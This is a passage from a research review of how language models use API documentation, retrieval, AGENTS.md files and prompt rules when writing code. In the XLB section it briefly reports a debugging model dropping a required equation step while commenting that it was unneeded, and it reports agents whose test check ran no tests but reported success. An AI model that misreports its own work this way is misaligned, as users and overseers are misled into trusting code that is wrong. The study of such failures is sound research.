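| Kind of change | Adoption rate, description only | Adoption rate, with documentation | Executable rate, description only | Executable rate, with documentation |
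|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced functions | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Changed functions | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
| New functions | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |

The overall averages give the three kinds equal weight, so the 45 replaced functions count as much as the 128 changed ones. The executable rate also ignores programs that did not adopt the change. For someone who wants working code, the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran matters more. By the paper's counts, this was 1,001 of 2,970 programs (34%) with the description and 1,712 (58%) with the documentation.

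With documentation, changed functions had the lowest rates on both measures. *When LLMs Lag Behind* suggests that the conflict between the documentation and what the model already knows is strongest when only a parameter differs, because the old usage still seems to fit. Replaced functions were easier, partly because many replacements were older functions that the models already knew.

Conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models had no old versions of new functions to fall back on, and more than a third of the programs that used new functions still failed to run. The measure may also make changed functions look harder than they are. If a function has gained an optional parameter, a program that calls it correctly without that parameter may count as ignoring the change.

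The documentation seems to have done more than supply missing facts. CodeLlama-13B used the recommended replacement for 7 of the 45 replaced functions when given only the description, and for 40 when given the documentation, even though some descriptions, such as the one for `scipy.histogram`, already name the replacement. A full page about the new function may have drawn more of the model's attention to it than one sentence did, or the model may have copied the usage examples. The experiment did not test the parts of the documentation separately.

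*Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) separated a function's signature, which specifies how to call it, from its written documentation, which specifies the values it accepts. But it did so for a different task, fuzzing, which means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A model had to work out the input rules for 240 functions, such as which parameters depend on each other. It did best when given both the signature and the documentation, with 98.8% of its answers passing validation.

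Larger models did not reliably write more programs that ran. With documentation, 167 of CodeLlama-7B's 270 programs ran, compared with 163 of CodeLlama-34B's. For DeepSeek-Coder, the numbers were 184 for the 6.7B version and 187 for the 33B version. The researchers ran the largest model of each open family in a compressed form to save memory, which may have slightly reduced those models' accuracy.

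### GPT-4o mini and the changed functions

GPT-4o mini was the strongest of the eleven models. These are the numbers of its programs that adopted the change and ran:

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | Documentation and step-by-step reasoning | Documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced functions (45) | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Changed functions (128) | 94 | 87 | 88 | 96 |
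| New functions (97) | 34 | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| All (270) | 153 (57%) | 195 (72%) | 202 (75%) | 215 (80%) |

Documentation doubled the number of working programs for new functions, as one would expect if the model had been guessing their parameters. For changed functions, however, the number fell from 94 to 87. Slightly more programs adopted the changes (124, up from 121), but more of those programs crashed.

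The drop of seven working programs may be chance, but the published totals are not enough to tell. Perhaps 20 programs stopped working when the researchers added the documentation and 13 others started working, in which case luck would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The totals would be the same if seven programs stopped working and none started, but luck would then produce such a difference less than 2% of the time.

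If the drop is real, the most likely reason is that GPT-4o mini's training had already covered most of what it needed. With the description alone, it wrote 94 working programs, while the next best model wrote 66. For a function that training covered well, one sentence about the new parameter may be enough. A full page offers many more parameters to try in a demonstration, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. Jain and colleagues also found that documentation helped with rare functions and hurt with common ones, but in their tests the search often supplied the wrong page.

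Another possibility is that the documentation and the library were different versions. The programs ran on the release that introduced each change. If the documentation came from a later release, it may have listed parameters that the earlier one did not have.

CodeLlama-13B was the only other model that did worse on changed functions when given the documentation; the remaining nine improved. It wrote 44 working programs without the documentation, 17 with it, and 77 when the prompt also asked for reasoning and a self-check. The documentation was the same in the last two cases, so it evidently contained enough information for those 77 programs.

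### Step-by-step reasoning and a self-check

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt that contained the documentation. The first told the model to analyse the change and the documentation before writing any code. The second also told it to check that its program was valid and runnable, did not use the old function, included all of the new function's required parameters, and contained no invented arguments. If any check failed, the model was to rewrite the program.

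Reasoning alone raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to 67.9%, and the self-check raised it further to 73.9%. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports the combined gain as 11.33%, a relative increase equivalent to 7.5 percentage points. Adoption of the change rose by only about two points, to 95%. The share of all 2,970 programs that both adopted the change and ran rose from 58% with documentation to 60% with reasoning and 67% with the self-check.

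The gain was uneven. Of the 282 additional working programs, 60 came from CodeLlama-13B's recovery on changed functions and 101 from the four DeepSeek-R1 models on new functions. Those four had done badly with documentation alone, with executable rates between 38% and 47%. Models that were already doing reasonably well usually gained less, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B lost two working programs.

The R1 models' results also suggest why the instruction to reason helped so little. These models reason before answering even without the instruction, and they produced 153 working programs for new functions with it and 155 without it. With the self-check, they produced 256.

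*When LLMs Lag Behind* explains this by arguing that some errors are easier to find in a finished program than to avoid while writing it. But the prompt told the models to output only the final, checked program, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had little room to write out a check. The list of four requirements may have worked partly as extra instructions. Testing a prompt that gave the same requirements without asking for a check would show how much the checking contributes.

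### What still went wrong

With documentation, reasoning and the self-check, a third of the programs still failed:

| Outcome | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the change and ran | 1,994 | 67.1% |
| Adopted the change but failed because of how it used the interface | 407 | 13.7% |
| Adopted the change but failed for an unrelated reason | 374 | 12.6% |
| Did not adopt the change | 195 | 6.6% |

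GPT-5 mini sorted the 781 crashes by cause. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of them, more than any other interface problem. This group includes both invented names and wrong calls, as this report uses those terms, because it covers parameters that do not exist and required parameters that are missing. Another 16% of the crashes came from false assumptions about how the function behaves, such as expecting the wrong return type or calling a method that the returned object does not have. The remaining interface failures, 9.5% of the crashes, were missing setup steps, such as imports, and calls in a context where they could not work, such as on badly prepared data.

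One of GPT-4o mini's programs used `cubature`, a new SciPy function for computing integrals. The program passed only parameters that exist, but it set `rule='genz-malek'`, which is not an accepted value. *When LLMs Lag Behind* classifies this as a hallucination, but it looks more like a misspelling, since SciPy's name for the rule is `genz-malik`.

The other 47.9% of the crashes came from syntax errors and other mistakes unrelated to the change, which no description of the function could be expected to prevent. Even if the models had used every documented function correctly, these mistakes would have crashed about one program in eight. Stronger models probably make far fewer of them.

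The 195 programs that did not adopt the change are the most direct evidence of models not following the prompt. Of these, 173 concerned changed functions, 19 new functions and only 3 replaced ones. In 82 programs (42.1%), the model left out what the description specified, usually a changed parameter. Another 32 (16.4%) used only the old function, and 24 (12.3%) mixed old and new usage. In 12 of the 19 programs that concerned new functions, the model invented a different function.

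Under the best prompt, therefore, only about 2% of all programs called an old function, even counting the mixed cases. Outdated knowledge may still have caused more failures than that, since a wrong parameter can come from an earlier version of the function. The published categories do not separate such parameters from ordinary guesses.

Some programs that ignored the change also worked. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. It failed to follow the instruction, but `np.unique` still exists and works just as well for a user who only wants the distinct values in a list.

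### How much the two measures can show

The automatic judge disagreed with people on 8.6% of the programs in the sample, more than the 6.6% of programs that did not adopt the change under the best prompt, so small differences in adoption between prompts or models mean little. GPT-5 mini also sorted failures by type, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. That is accurate enough to show that interface errors and unrelated errors were both common, but not which was more common, because the split was 52.1% to 47.9%.

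A larger problem is that the study takes running as the sign of correct use. A constructed example from the public goods game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a new version of the game changes `opponent_cooperators` from a count of opponents to a share between 0 and 1. The prompt describes the change, but the model still writes this:

```python
return Action.C if history.opponent_cooperators[-1] >= 2 else Action.D
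```

A share is never 2 or more, so the strategy always defects once it reaches this line. The program runs without an error and uses the changed attribute, so a judge that reads it quickly might count it as adopting the change. The executable rate would then count this failure as a success. The rate of correct programs is therefore probably lower than the 67% that adopted the change and ran.

*NovelAPIBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of functions that libraries added or changed after 1 December 2023, tests code more strictly. Programs must run with the new library version and also satisfy assertions, which check that results are correct. For example, an assertion that the strategy returns `Action.C` when given a game history in which all opponents cooperated would catch the mistake above. The benchmark also separates several kinds of knowledge about a function, including its documented usage,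 the method behind it and its source code, so researchers can test which kind a model needs.

The choice of models also limits the results. The researchers had to use old models, whose training had ended before the changes. Cipollone and colleagues provide some newer evidence from models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt described the function that belonged in a missing call, every model's score rose by 10 to 20 points out of 100. But their test mainly measures what models remember, so it doesn't show how well they follow complete documentation that contradicts their training.

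### A short interface and newer models

The group study by Willis and colleagues had a much better outcome. In its current version, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 cooperative and 512 exploitative strategies for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The researchers say that strategies rarely failed their validation tests.

The researchers do not give a failure rate, so the result is hard to compare with an executable rate. An initial failure rate of 1% would mean about 92 failed strategies, and 5% would mean about 460. Some people would call either rate rare. The rate can't be estimated from the final set, because the researchers replaced every strategy that failed. The final set may also contain silent failures, such as the comparison of `True` with `Action.C`, since the tests mainly checked that the code was safe to run.

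Willis and colleagues' earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, which used code written by ChatGPT-4o, shows less about how well the programs fitted their interface. When a program had a bug, the researchers repaired it by hand if it was clear what the code was meant to do, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated a new one. They did not count the repairs. This was reasonable for a study of cooperation, but the finished programs are partly the researchers' work.

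In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the earlier study with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model turned its own strategy descriptions into Python and had to replace any strategy that stopped with an error, until there were 25 working strategies for each attitude and prompt style. This study doesn't report a failure rate either. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that, because each model wrote its own code, apparent differences in cooperation between models may partly be differences in how faithfully they coded their strategies.

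The first version of that study also had an error that testing individual programs could not have caught. Generation had stopped early for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving two of its sets with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. The tournaments still ran and produced results. With complete sets, cooperation was the most frequent outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from 9.

### Why the results differ

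Several differences between the experiments could explain why documentation left so many failures in one and few in the other.

The game's interface is small. A strategy reads at most a few attributes and returns one of two values, while a program that uses a SciPy function may need several parameters, each with its own rules. If a model gets each detail right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a program with five details has no mistakes in about 90% of cases (0.98⁵), but one with 20 details has none in only about 67% (0.98²⁰). The game also supplies a strategy's data, whereas the library programs had to create suitable data first, which gave the models more chances to make errors unrelated to the documented function.

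The game also conflicts less with what models learned in training. They may have learned habits from Axelrod, but they had not learned an older version of this `history` object. In the library experiment, however, the new functions had no older version either, and GPT-4o mini's programs adopted and ran only 68 of the 97 even with documentation.

The newer models may be the most important factor. In the February version of the group study, which used equally simple games, Willis and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b write 600 descriptions each and kept only those that the model managed to implement. A short interface was therefore not enough for these older models to implement every description. Willis and colleagues say the filtering probably favoured simpler strategies. The ParShift experiment by Fachada and colleagues also suggests that the choice of model matters, since GPT-4.1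 and Grok 3 succeeded every time with documentation that nine smaller models never managed to use.

Each of these comparisons changes more than one factor at once. Llama and Mistral are older than the three current models and lack a reasoning stage, and Mistral 7b is also very small. To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same recent models both tasks, then change the game's interface to contradict the published version. If the models handled the original game well but failed on the altered one, conflict with training would be the likely cause. If they handled both versions of the game but failed on the library functions, the size of the interface or the need to prepare data would be more likely.

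## Incomplete, retrieved and redundant documentation

In the experiment with 270 library changes, two researchers had checked the documentation, which covered exactly the function each model needed. Programmers often lack such documentation. The documentation in a prompt may leave out a fact, cover the wrong function, describe an old version or repeat what the model can already read in the code.

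### Missing facts and extra words

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) measured the effect of missing facts with a task that needs almost no programming skill. A model had to return five settings, such as `max_retries = 5`, that it could find only in a written description. Flash-lite, a small model in Google's Gemini family, returned one, three or five settings when the description contained that many, and none when it had no description.

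The length of the description made no difference. Flash-lite and Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion weights, each found all five settings in all eight attempts, both with a 38-word description and with a 664-word one.

A harder version had 28 settings, many with similar names such as `max_retries`, `max_retry_delay` and `connection_max_retries`. The short description again gave perfect results, but the long one, which only paraphrased the setting names, scored zero. When Arman and Molybog added the exact names to the long description without removing the filler, every model they tried got every value right.

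A description of a library can fail in the same way. "The history records how many opponents cooperated in each round" is true of the public goods game, but it omits the name `opponent_cooperators`, which a model would then have to guess. ParShift's documentation was unclear, and an exact list of keys might also have prevented many of the crashes with that library.

Length could still matter when models write code from documentation, because even the experiment's 664 words is short for library documentation, and looking up a value is much easier than writing a program that combines several functions.

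### A rule that only the documentation contains

Arman and Molybog also tested when a description adds something to code that the model can read. One of their examples is a program that decides whether a user may perform an action, based on a list of rules that each allow or deny an action. The existing method goes through the rules in the order given and returns the first one that matches. But according to the description, the matching rule with the highest priority should apply, and at equal priority a denial should override a permission. The model had to add a method that does this.

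Suppose a low-priority rule lets all staff open a file, and a high-priority rule further down the list denies it to trainees. If a trainee asks for the file, the existing method allows access when it should deny it. A model can't infer the correct result from the code, because nothing in the code acts on the priorities.

Flash-lite failed in all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The results were the same for two other small programs built the same way. When a description only repeated what the code showed, as with a real file of 423 lines, Flash-lite succeeded with or without it.

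Documentation generated from the code could not fill this gap. OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents, correctly reported that the program ignores priorities. With that documentation, Flash-lite failed in all four attempts, as it did with none. Someone who knows what the code is supposed to do has to write the rule down. These programs were built to have such a gap, so the results don't show how often real libraries have one.

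### Descriptions with and without the source code

A good description can partly replace code that a model cannot see. Arman and Molybog took eleven bug-fixing tasks from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and removed the faulty file. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to recreate the whole file with the bug fixed. On average, it passed 8% of the tests when given only the bug report, 21% when also given an ordinary description of the missing file, and 71% when that description was optimized.

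The optimized descriptions came from an automatic search for better instructions for the model that writes them. The search kept a new set of instructions if another model could rebuild files more accurately from the resulting descriptions. Under the selected instructions, each description had to include every import, the exact signatures and default values, the literal values of constants, and the conditions under which each error occurs. Even so, code written from the descriptions passed only about 10% of the tests on two of the eleven files, because their descriptions left out too much.

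The benefit disappeared when the model could read the source. In these tests, a task counted as solved only if all the relevant tests passed:

| Tasks | Model | Bug report alone | With short description | With full description | With notes from related past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 from several projects | Qwen 3.6 | 14 | – | 11 | – |
| 15 from Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 4 | – |
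| 32 from Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 16 | – | – |
| 29 from Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | – | – | 15 |
| 58 from several projects | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 29 | – | 30 |

In the largest test, the short description of about 80 words changed the outcome of only six tasks, five of them for the worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so the description may have done no harm, but it didn't help much. The full description did worst on the 15 Django tasks. Arman and Molybog say it led the model to rewrite files that needed only a small change.

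They also say that a control confirmed their evaluation could detect a real improvement. The control's result was 15 against 14 on the 29 Django tasks. The short description had the same one-task margin on the 32 Django tasks, which they treat as indistinguishable from zero, so the control adds little evidence that the evaluation could detect an improvement.

These descriptions covered the file the model was repairing, not a library it was calling. But an agent can often read an installed library's source too, and then a description of the library may be just as redundant.

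Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, tested how much documentation adds to code by asking questions about ten well-known Python projects. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered from memory, then with the code but no comments or documentation, and then with everything. GPT-5.4 graded the answers. The average scores, from 0 to 1, were:

| Questions | From memory | Code only | Code and documentation |
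|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 written from the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The code added far more than the documentation, even for questions written from the documentation. The near-zero gain from documentation in the first row was expected because the researchers had filtered those questions so that the code was enough to answer them. The gain of 0.071 in the second row is more informative, and all four models improved there. The gain may be small partly because the stripped code still contained descriptive names and type annotations, from which a model can infer a lot.

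A small gain in an average score can still matter to a programmer, because one detail can decide whether a call works. The documentation mostly made the answers more complete by supplying such details, including special cases and warnings about deprecated functions.

### Retrieved documentation for little-known libraries

A model depends much more on documentation when it cannot read a library's code and has seen little of it in training. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Polars handles tables, GeoPandas handles geographic data, Ibis provides one interface to many databases, and Ivy does the same for machine-learning libraries. A model saw the first lines of a short program and the program's expected output, and had to write the missing call.

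The researchers used retrieval, which automatically searches for documentation pages and adds them to the prompt. With five retrieved pages, the average success rate of four models (GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite) rose by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. For Ibis, it rose from 19% to 57%, and to 74% when the researchers supplied only the right page. Even for the very popular pandas, retrieval raised the average from 56% to 80%.

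Chen and colleagues deleted one part of a page at a time to find out which part matters most. Deleting the code examples cut the larger Qwen model's success rates from 66–82% to 22–39%. Deleting the verbal description made little difference, and deleting the parameter list helped slightly. The results don't show how much the signature contributes, because the study treats it as part of the description.

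This does not establish that examples are by far the most important part of the documentation, because each task came from the example on the function's own page. The model only had to copy the missing line from that page. The search benefited too, because it matched the code in the task with the same code on the page.

The researchers repeated the test with 133 Ivy functions whose pages now had a different example from the one in the task. They supplied the right page every time and added a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

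| Model | No documentation | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Deleting the example now helped the four models without a reasoning stage. These models often copied details from the example that did not fit the task. In one case, the page's example passed the value `'VALID'` to a function, and the larger Qwen model copied that value although the task needed `'SAME'`. When the researchers added four more examples, two with each value, the model got the call right.

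Ivy's functions resemble PyTorch's, so models may need its examples less than those of a less familiar library. But the result fits Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that a function's name and list of arguments gave StarCoder2-3B nearly all the benefit of the full documentation. It also suggests a weakness in a retrieval method by Majdoub and colleagues that discards explanations and keeps only import lines and short usage examples. For Ivy, all five models did worse with the example alone than with the full page. The method may still work well for correcting wrong imports, since an example shows the exact import line.

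A search can fail to retrieve the right page. When Chen and colleagues wrote the Polars tasks as requests in plain English, the five pages retrieved included the right one for only 31% of the tasks. The models' average success rate still rose from 21% to 43%. Similar pages can also cause errors, as wrong pages did in CloudAPIBench. In one Polars task, the search returned the pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`, and the larger Qwen model used the wrong function. It succeeded when given only the right page.

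Stronger models may gain less from retrieval, at least if they can run code. In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), Hellin, Jang and colleagues had two open models use the Python library IfcOpenShell to answer 514 questions about digital models of buildings. Both language models could run code repeatedly and look at the results. With retrieved documentation, the weaker one, GLM 4.5 Air, improved from 25.7% to 30.6% correct. GLM 4.7 improved only from 56.0% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

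The library's documentation did not contain everything the models needed. For example, the width of a door may be stored as `Width`, `Rough Width`, `NominalWidth` or the German `Breite (B)`, depending on the software that produced the file. A model has to open the file to find out which name it uses.

### Documentation supplied or looked up

A user can put documentation in the prompt or let the agent look it up. Many coding agents automatically load a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe their project. Some can also use "skills", which are packages of instructions and documentation that an agent opens when it judges them relevant.

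In January 2026, the software company Vercel compared the two in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. The tasks required new functions of Next.js 16, a framework for building websites, that were not in the models' training data:

| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

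The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases, which explains why the skill alone did not help. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched the web when Cipollone and colleagues offered it web search. When Vercel instructed agents to open the skill, they did better if told to explore the project first than if told only that they must open the skill.

The index behind the 100% result was a compressed list of file names, so the agent still had to open the files. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered from training. The test therefore compares two ways of getting an agent to look something up, and does not show that agents do best with the full documentation in the prompt.

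Vercel has a commercial interest in the result because it develops Next.js and sells hosting for websites built with it. Its page doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks. The published pass rates are all multiples of one nineteenth, so there were probably 19 tasks. If so, the agent passed four more tasks with the index than with the skill plus instructions.

Independent tests of AGENTS.md files found much less benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and files written by the models themselves lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The model-written files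 also raised costs by 23%, because the agents ran more tests and read more files.

The agents followed the files. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Most of the files also contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also compared text in the prompt with text the agent had to open. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, passed 53% of its runs with neither, 56% with AGENTS.md in the prompt and 56% with files to open. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 59%, 57% and 53%. With at most 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. In two of the three projects, the files to open also contained at least ten times as much text as AGENTS.md, so the comparison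 does not isolate the effect of how the text was delivered.

Khatri examined the failures and found that, in the near misses, the agents had chosen the wrong design or made a mistake in the details. They had not lacked a fact that AGENTS.md could have supplied. This probably explains most of the difference from Vercel's result, since Vercel chose functions the model could not know, while the independent tests used ordinary repairs in projects whose code the agents could read.

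An agent that looks things up can reject a page and try another, which a fixed search can't do. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes an agent trying to set the velocity of a ball in simulation software. It opened the page for the command `ball property`, found that the page covered something else, and went back to the list of commands.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that coding agents ran a test immediately after reading documentation only about a quarter as often as one would otherwise expect. Reading documentation may discourage testing, or agents may read it before they have written anything to test.

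### Outdated instruction files

An agent that follows its instruction file will also follow any outdated lines in it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three such lines from real projects. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs with the outdated line, a corrected line or no line in the file.

One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents had usually passed its output through a second command that shortens text, which reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code therefore tested nothing.

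The agents noticed the outdated command in time and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected line. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 actions with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one, although this difference is only suggestive after correcting for multiple comparisons. Deleting the line did not reduce the number of actions Sonnet needed, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

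The other two outdated lines mattered less. Agents followed an outdated procedure in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report did not name the faulty function. They never used an outdated file location, because none of the tasks required that file. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the outdated line would remain in the next session.

An outdated description of data can cause a silent failure, for example when a file still calls `opponent_cooperators` a count after it has become a share. An outdated reference to a deleted folder is easier to catch, because trying to use the folder produces a message that an agent can notice.

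Conflicts over coding style are similar, because the program works whichever style the agent follows. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and Wu with 40 Python projects whose instruction files specified conventions that differed from those in the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. When Xu and Wu added one sentence telling the agents to prioritize the existing code, the agents mostly did so.

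## Rules, prohibitions and self-checks in the prompt

A prompt can describe an interface or tell the model what to do with it. For example, "`my_actions` holds `True` for each round in which the player cooperated" is a description. "Never compare an entry of `my_actions` with `Action.C`" is an instruction, which a model could obey without knowing the reason. Some sentences do both, such as "The value must be a float" (a number with a decimal point), which states a type and requires it.

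An instruction can provide information that no documentation contains, such as which of two suitable libraries the user prefers. It can also omit information needed to follow it, such as when it gives a library's version number without describing that version's interface.

### Six rules for a fluid simulation library

In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025) had models extend XLB, a Python library that simulates fluids. The tasks included adding a solver for a new equation and programming what happens at the edges of the simulated area. One model, the Generator, wrote the code with all of XLB's source in its prompt, and an ordinary program then tested it. If Python reported an error, a second model, the Debugger, rewrote the code. The Debugger's prompt also contained XLB's source and a list of rules against errors the researchers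 had seen before.

They describe six of these rules:

| Error | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays of mismatched sizes in calls to `einsum`, a function for sums over arrays | "Do not use the function einsum()" | Worked |
| Import of `jmp`, a real library that was not installed | "Do not import library jmp" | Worked |
| Results saved as images or plain tables | "You must produce the .vtk, .vtu files for evaluation" | Worked |
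| Use of the variable `omega` before the code defines it | "The variable omega must be provided" | Failed |
| A value of the wrong type in `omega` | "The constant omega must be a float" | Failed |
| Import of `PeriodicBC`, a class that XLB does not have | "You cannot import PeriodicBC from src/boundary_conditions.py" | Failed |

The models were o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from late 2024 or January 2025. Wu and colleagues don't report which model made each error, or how often it occurred with and without the corresponding rule. The table therefore lists what three researchers observed in one project and doesn't measure the rules' effect.

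The form of the rules doesn't explain the results. Two of the three rules that worked are prohibitions, but so is one of the three that failed. All three prohibitions are specific, and anyone can check them by searching the code for a name.

A more likely difference is what the model could do instead. A program that doesn't need `jmp` can leave it out, and there are other well-known ways to do what `einsum` does. But several of the test cases called for periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves one side of the simulated area re-enters on the other. The rule against `PeriodicBC` ruled out the obvious way to request them and gave no alternative. XLB uses periodic boundaries by default, so a more helpful rule might have been "For periodic boundaries, write nothing." The researchers did not try this. The two `omega` rules have a similar gap, since neither gives the source of the value.

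A prohibition also puts the forbidden name into the prompt, which could make the model more likely to write it. That may have happened with `PeriodicBC`, but the rules against `jmp` and `einsum` worked even though they also named what they prohibited.

### Why renaming a variable helped

In XLB, `omega` is a number that controls how quickly the simulated fluid settles. When the two rules failed, Wu and colleagues renamed the variable `freq_val`, and both errors disappeared.

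They suggest two explanations. The name `omega` occurs so often in XLB that the models may have mistaken it for a global variable, available everywhere in a program, when it is local. Or the models may have learned from public programs that never assign a value to a variable called `omega`, because they receive the number as an argument or write out its formula where they need it.

If the researchers changed the name throughout the library, the result favours the second explanation. `freq_val` would then occur as often as `omega` had, and in the same places, so a model confused by how often the name occurs should have stayed confused. A third possibility is that `freq_val` is a clearer name. "Val" suggests a single value, which might be enough to stop a model from assigning something else.

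A further experiment could separate these explanations by renaming the variable to `qx7`, which is both rare and meaningless. The errors should disappear with this name too if habits from training caused them, but come back if clarity was what helped. To test the first explanation, the researchers could keep the name `omega` and show the model only a small part of the library, where the name is less frequent. They would need to count the errors over many runs of each version to rule out that the errors stopped by chance.

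Wu and colleagues added an empty class called `PeriodicBC` to the library so that the models' import no longer failed. This is probably harmless in XLB, where boundaries are periodic anyway. Elsewhere, the same change could turn a visible error into a silent failure. Suppose the public goods game were given an empty list called `opponent_actions` to stop the crashes. The strategy meant to punish repeat offenders would loop over the empty list, find no offenders and cooperate in every round.

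The rules also did nothing to prevent silent failures, in which the program runs but gives a wrong result. These caused most of the unsuccessful attempts. Across four tasks, with ten attempts per model on each, 69 of 120 attempts produced a correct program. In one failure, the Debugger left out the step that makes the fluid carry a substance along, and wrote in a comment that the equation didn't need it. The program ran, but the substance spread out without moving downstream. Wu and colleagues observed that the Debugger sometimes solved the wrong equation after several rounds of fixing errors.

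### Required steps and formats

Some rules are part of the interface, such as scikit-learn's requirement to call `fit` before `predict`. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, tested whether agents follow such rules when the prompt states them. The agents called functions one at a time, rather than writing programs, to carry out requests such as playing a film or changing the colour of a lamp.

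The instructions required the agent to make sure a device was on before setting its colour, and to turn it on if necessary. When a user asked for an orange bathroom light, the agent should have looked up the lamp, called `power_on` and then called `color_set`. Agents often skipped the `power_on` call, so the `color_set` call failed. Claude 4 Sonnet, even with reasoning switched on, was right in 68.4% of the conversations that required `power_on`, and GPT-OSS-120B was right in 89.5%. These percentages would fit 13 and 17 successes in 19 conversations. If the test was that small, the difference between the models could easily be chance, but both sometimes missed a rule that a person would find simple.

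The prompt's length may have been part of the problem. It described 86 functions in about 34,000 tokens, and the rule about lamps was a small part of that. The study did not repeat the test with a short prompt, which would show whether the agents overlooked the rule or saw it but did not apply it.

Agents had similar trouble with formats. One function required a parcel number with the carrier's name in front, as in `UPS-16`, but agents passed just `16`. Another required durations in ISO 8601 format, in which two hours is `PT2H`. When the researchers added such format rules to functions that had none, the average accuracy of ten models fell from 66.3% to 58.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell the most, from 78.3% to 54.3%. Reasoning did not seem to help, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored 69.6% with and without it.

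All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules better. Even for these models, adding a format rule lowered accuracy by about eight points on average, so most correct calls stayed correct. Accuracy fell because the rules gave the models one more detail to get right.

### Asking for a particular version

A version number is the shortest way to specify an interface in a prompt, but it leaves the most for the model to recall. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of instruction with 328 Python problems involving 26 libraries. Each prompt named a library version, and hidden tests ran the model's code with that version. The versions were released between 2014 and 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The difficulty was choosing the right interface from the several they had learned.

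The best models solved about half of the problems in a single attempt:

| Model | Version named in the prompt | Version named, with retrieved documentation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.8% | 45.1% |

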